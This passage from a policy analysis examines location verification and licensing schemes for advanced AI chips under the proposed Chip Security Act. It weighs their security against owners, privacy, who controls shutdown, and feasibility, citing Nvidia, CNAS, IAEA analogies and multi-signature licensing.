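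In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The objection has legal as well as technical force, because the committee's text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A company could therefore resist a ping requirement by arguing that the technology was not ready.

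Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's report on the interview, Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

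Foster has a stake in the answer, and a remembered conversation is weak evidence. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, because less than three weeks after the interview the company made a location tool compulsory for a whole class of foreign customers, which would be odd if it thought checking location was infeasible. It is still uncertain how well the tool works against people trying to defeat it and what can be done for older chips, so the association's word "untested" is still partly fair on those points.

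Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before Scott's committee on 3 December. He told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling and adds that no company can stop it alone. The statement takes no position on the Chip Security Act.

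### After a failed check

IAPS lists several possible consequences of a failed check, from investigating the owner, to limiting what the chip can do, to disabling it completely. One intermediate penalty would slow the links between chips until the owner explained what had happened. This would hamper the training of a large model across many processors while leaving each processor usable.

False alarms do more harm as the penalty for a failed check rises. If 100,000 chips each answer once a day and one check in a thousand fails because of ordinary network trouble, there will be 100 failures a day. If a failure leads only to a query, the verifier's software can repeat the check, and staff need to look only at chips that keep failing. If each failure stops a chip, 100 chips go down every day, and losing even a few can interrupt a training run that depends on all its chips. Designers could allow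 several days of retries before a shutdown, but smuggled chips would also keep working during that time.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) proposes the strict version, in which a chip must attest securely to its location "in order to function". Governments would require tamper-resistant, always-on location mechanisms on the next generation of AI chips, because a mechanism its owner can switch off cannot show that the chip is not running somewhere it shouldn't be. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is concerned with more than export controls. He wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, and argues that they could lose it if too many chips end up in places nobody can trace.

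Barnett's condition addresses chips that do not report their location. Under Nvidia's present arrangement, a chip that a smuggler keeps off the network still works and leaves a gap in someone's records, whereas under Barnett's proposal it would not compute. The location check in effect becomes an operating licence, with the same exposure for lawful owners to outages and the licensor's decisions. An air-gapped site could not answer an outside server, so it would need some other trusted proof of location. If the kill-switch clause survives, the Chip Security Act would give Commerce no authority to impose such a condition.

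## How to judge a scheme: security, privacy, control and feasibility

A regulator comparing these designs needs to know whether the chip's owner can defeat the check, what the check reveals about that owner, who can use it to stop a chip, and whether it can be deployed on enough chips to matter. Improving a design on one of these criteria often makes it worse on another. For example, a shorter licence stops a smuggler sooner but gives the licensor more power over everyone else.

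### Security when the owner holds the chip

The protections on today's AI chips come mostly from cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data from other customers, hackers and curious administrators. Nobody expects the data-centre operator to take a processor apart. In a check-in scheme, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who can keep it on a laboratory bench for months.

CNAS's three settings describe how much attackers will spend and whether they fear discovery, while Ansari sorts attackers by who they are. Companies evading a rule will mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded smuggling ring can also buy equipment for physical attacks. In voltage glitching, the attacker disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks a signature, hoping it will accept an invalid licence. In power analysis, the attacker measures the electricity the chip draws while signing a message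 and works out the private key from the pattern. A state laboratory can also edit the chip's wiring with a focused ion beam.

Key theft is especially damaging to location checks, because a computer in a permitted country could use the stolen key to answer for the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A real scheme would have to identify hundreds of thousands of chips as they age, even when owners try to imitate the fingerprints.

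The most serious threat may be a software flaw, because once one person finds it, every owner can easily copy the bypass. The risk is realistic, since users defeated Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining. CNAS proposes requiring chips to install security updates to keep running, but a chip whose licence check has already been bypassed can run without a new licence or the update.

Physical attacks are harder to spread because the attacker has to repeat them on each chip, so a licence check that every expert can defeat might still ruin a smuggling business. As an invented example, suppose a smuggler buys chips for $30,000 each and sells them in China for $40,000. Bypassing the check costs $3,000 per chip and destroys one chip in ten. For each chip bought, the smuggler then spends $33,000 and takes in $36,000 on average, so the profit falls from $10,000 to $3,000. If the smuggler has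 ten workbenches that each unlock one chip a day, a shipment of 10,000 chips would also take 1,000 days.

Avellar and Grunewald defend imperfect verification on these grounds, and CSET expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs as well as generate leads. The argument is weaker against a state that will pay almost any price for computing power. Ansari thinks even a state could not economically edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could put the same weakness into a whole production run.

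Ansari also doubts one proposed defence, Petrie's embedded off-switches, which allow about 40,000 transistors for each security block. Judging by smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari thinks that limit will be tight once designers add protection against glitching and power analysis.

Tamper evidence lowers the standard the hardware has to meet. The chip need not survive every attack if the attack leaves a mark that someone will later find. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. Inspectors need not examine every chip, either. If an owner has tampered with a fraction *q* of the chips at a site, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

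1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 5% of the chips have been altered, inspectors who sample 60 have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 1% have been altered, they would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. These figures hold only if the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it and the altered chips are at the site.

### What a check-in gives away

Every design reveals a chip's identity, and live licensing and location checks also reveal its network address. A live licensor will probably want the firmware version too. A regulator that demands proof that offline licences have been used learns roughly how long the chip has run.

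None of the designs needs the user's data or a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes this point about timed checks and adds that they do not reveal a chip's exact location. That is correct as a description of the messages, since a timed reply can be little more than a signed random number.

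The records can still be sensitive in bulk. Logs covering 100,000 chips would show how many processors a company owns and which of its sites are growing. Live licensing would also show when an idle cluster starts to run day and night, which a competitor might read as the start of a large training run. Location estimates can become more precise as the verifier adds landmarks, and a chip's network address may identify the building's internet provider regardless of the timing data.

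Owners also have to trust that the firmware sends nothing else. They could route check-ins through their own server and let it pass only messages of the expected size and format, but random-looking fields could still hide data. A signature method that permits only one valid signature per message would prevent the firmware from hiding data in the signature. Publishing the code would also help if owners could confirm that their chips run it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes an open-source, auditable design for a security device attached to the AI chip.

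A related design anonymises the pings to protect the owner. If a reply proves only that some registered chip is in Malaysia, the verifier cannot build a profile of one company's fleet, but it is also harder to tell which chip failed to answer. Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension.

That tension grows when a regulator wants to know what a chip is computing. Lennart Heim, who researches how to govern AI through its hardware, and his colleagues judged detailed verification of workloads "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", as Ansari quotes them. Confidential computing is getting closer to allowing verification without that access. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have also warned that intrusive controls on computing power could infringe civil liberties. The privacy claim is therefore sound for a check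 that covers identity and rough location, if someone limits who keeps the records and for how long, but it does not extend to a scheme that inspects how chips are used.

CNAS argued in December 2024 that a lack of export controls could be worse for privacy, because governments might then need intrusive surveillance to keep adversaries from misusing AI. This argument supports a narrow check on chips over broad monitoring of users, but it doesn't justify collecting more data than the check requires.

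### Who can refuse, and who can steal the key

The dispute over remote control became public in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Washington had cleared for sale in China about two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted explanations and proof. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator mentioned US lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

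Nvidia denied having any back door, meaning a hidden way to access or control its chips. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a fuller reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use Nvidia's processors, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do far more damage than a chip smuggler. The post compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

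Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read protected messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. The comparison fits licensing only in part, because a chip that checks licences with a public key gives the licensor no way to read the owner's data. But it does give the licensor, or anyone who steals the licensor's key, power over whether other people's machines work, and better encryption cannot remove that part of the objection.

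Reporting schemes escape much of this criticism. Transformer notes that timed location checks need neither a back door nor a kill switch. In its post, Nvidia itself accepts optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, although it later decided to require its location tool for foreign neoclouds.

Foreign buyers may still doubt, with some reason, that reporting will stay separate from control. Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster plans a stricter bill than the Chip Security Act for the new year. The bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. A buyer who accepts location software today could reasonably ask what a future update might add.

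The Chinese inquiry also shows how hard such doubts are to settle. Nvidia can demonstrate that a chip responds to a location check, but it cannot easily rule out a hidden function among billions of transistors. Outside experts could examine an open design, but they would still have to verify that the factory followed it.

#### Would several signers help?

A licensor might refuse renewal for a good reason, by mistake, or to win a trade dispute. Petrie proposes requiring several signatures to defend against key theft, which would also prevent any single body from issuing licences alone. But this requirement can make it easier to block genuine licences.

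Suppose that five governments each hold a key, and that each is unreachable on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Governments needed to block a licence | Chance of too few signers on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a sole licensor | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |
| All five | 5 | 1 | 4.9% |

Unanimity protects best against stolen keys, but it lets any one government stop every chip. It is also the least reliable rule, because one missing signature prevents renewal. The majority rule protects well against both stolen keys and a single government's veto, but only if the signers are independent. Three close allies might refuse together, and a committee of rivals would do little to reassure a country without a key.

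Another possibility is to let chips run unless several jurisdictions agree to disable them. An honest owner's chips would then keep working even if a signer could not be reached. But the shutdown order has to reach the chip, and a smuggler can keep the chip offline. Renewable licences work against disconnected chips because a chip eventually stops working if its licence isn't renewed, which is also why lawful owners dislike them.

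Checking several signatures on a licence is ordinary cryptography. The unsolved problems are institutional: who chooses the signers, how they protect their keys, and what happens when one does not respond. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs, a category that includes jointly approved operating licences, as "speculative" and finds no prototype. The IAEA is only a limited precedent because it works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

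Even under a well-designed signing rule, owners would need some protection against a wrongful refusal. The law could list the permitted grounds for refusal, require the licensor to give reasons and let a court order renewal. Stored licences would give owners time to appeal. An owner with four of the 18-day licences described earlier would have about 73 days to win an appeal before the chips stopped.

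### Can it reach enough chips?

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. Software location checks are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Hardware licences are a step behind. Remote disablement also faces a political obstacle, because many governments would reject it. Ansari finds that mechanisms that monitor or rely on administrative rules are generally much closer to use than the technical ones a treaty would most need.

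Tech Policy Press disagrees with Ansari about location, calling real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale". But Nvidia's tool is already in use on a large scale, which supports Ansari's view for periodic checks on cooperative owners.

Check-ins are harder to apply to chips already sold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that check-in mechanisms do not exist on current hardware, and that engineers cannot add them to chips that lack certain firmware. Many types of deployed chip would therefore stay outside a scheme for the rest of their useful lives. Nvidia's location tool shows that the first claim is now too broad. Petrie's firmware licences are compatible with the second, since they also rely on protections already in the chip.

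Even on a suitable chip, somebody has to install the update. An honest owner may do so to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler in Shenzhen has no such reason. Retrofitting can therefore help prevent future diversion, but it does little to recover control over chips that have already been diverted.

How much this gap matters depends on how fast new chips replace old ones. If the computing capacity sold each year doubles, and every new chip has the mechanism, chips from before the scheme would make up half of all capacity after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. With slower growth, their share would fall more slowly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also warns that developers could exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing by combining old, unregistered chips with new, tracked ones in a single training run.

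A scheme also misses chips from manufacturers that do not take part. Transformer describes a fear that mandatory tracking could push foreign customers towards suppliers such as China's Huawei, though it judged Huawei far behind its US rivals in quality and scale. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival country's own chip development, while overly lenient ones let evasion continue.

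The risk of driving customers away may matter less in China than it seems to. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Washington's decision to sell Nvidia's H200 there does not appear to have changed China's drive to develop its own AI technology. If access to good American chips does not slow that effort, leaving out a tracking requirement is unlikely to slow it either. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia differ because many have no policy of replacing American chips and might be put off by the terms of sale.

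The US government can impose conditions on AI chips partly because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Ansari warns that more companies may be able to make them before hardware licensing is ready. Designers would then have a sound mechanism but no way to get it into other countries' chips.

Manufacturers have mixed incentives at best to build these mechanisms. Nvidia has already been paid by the time a reseller diverts a chip, and a visible control feature may drive away honest customers. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* observes that chip companies have not led the development of these mechanisms, although the CNAS timeline assumed they would. As a remedy, CNAS has proposed conditional export licensing, which would reward companies that build the mechanisms in by making exports easier. That could make the mechanisms a selling point, but the reward must go only to mechanisms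 that work, or companies will build the cheapest one that qualifies.

Government policy can change faster than hardware. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Once the government allows a chip to be sold to China, checking that it is outside China loses most of its purpose. A chip company deciding whether to spend years on hardware licensing has to guess whether the policy will still be in place when the work is finished.

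O'Gara and colleagues list further open problems. Mechanisms must work across different chip designs and network layouts without disrupting the clusters they protect, and researchers still have to work out what that would cost and how long it would take. These problems are much smaller for a tool that only reports than for one that can halt a training run.

The table applies the four tests to the main designs as they stand in December 2026.

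| | Live licensing | Offline licensing | Report-only location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security:** how could an owner defeat it? | Bypass the licence check | Bypass the check or meter, or stockpile licences | Steal the chip's key, or keep the chip offline |
| **Privacy:** what does it reveal? | Identity, network address, times in use and probably firmware version | Identity and application details; also past use if the regulator requires proof | Identity, network address and rough location |
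| **Control:** what can the outside party do? | Stop the chip within one check-in interval | Stop the chip after its stored licences run out | Investigate or refuse future sales, but not stop the chip |
| **Feasibility:** how close is it? | No working scheme for AI chips that resists a determined owner | Firmware version designed for some existing chips; stronger hardware needs years of work | In use on recent Nvidia chips, with little evidence on deliberate evasion |
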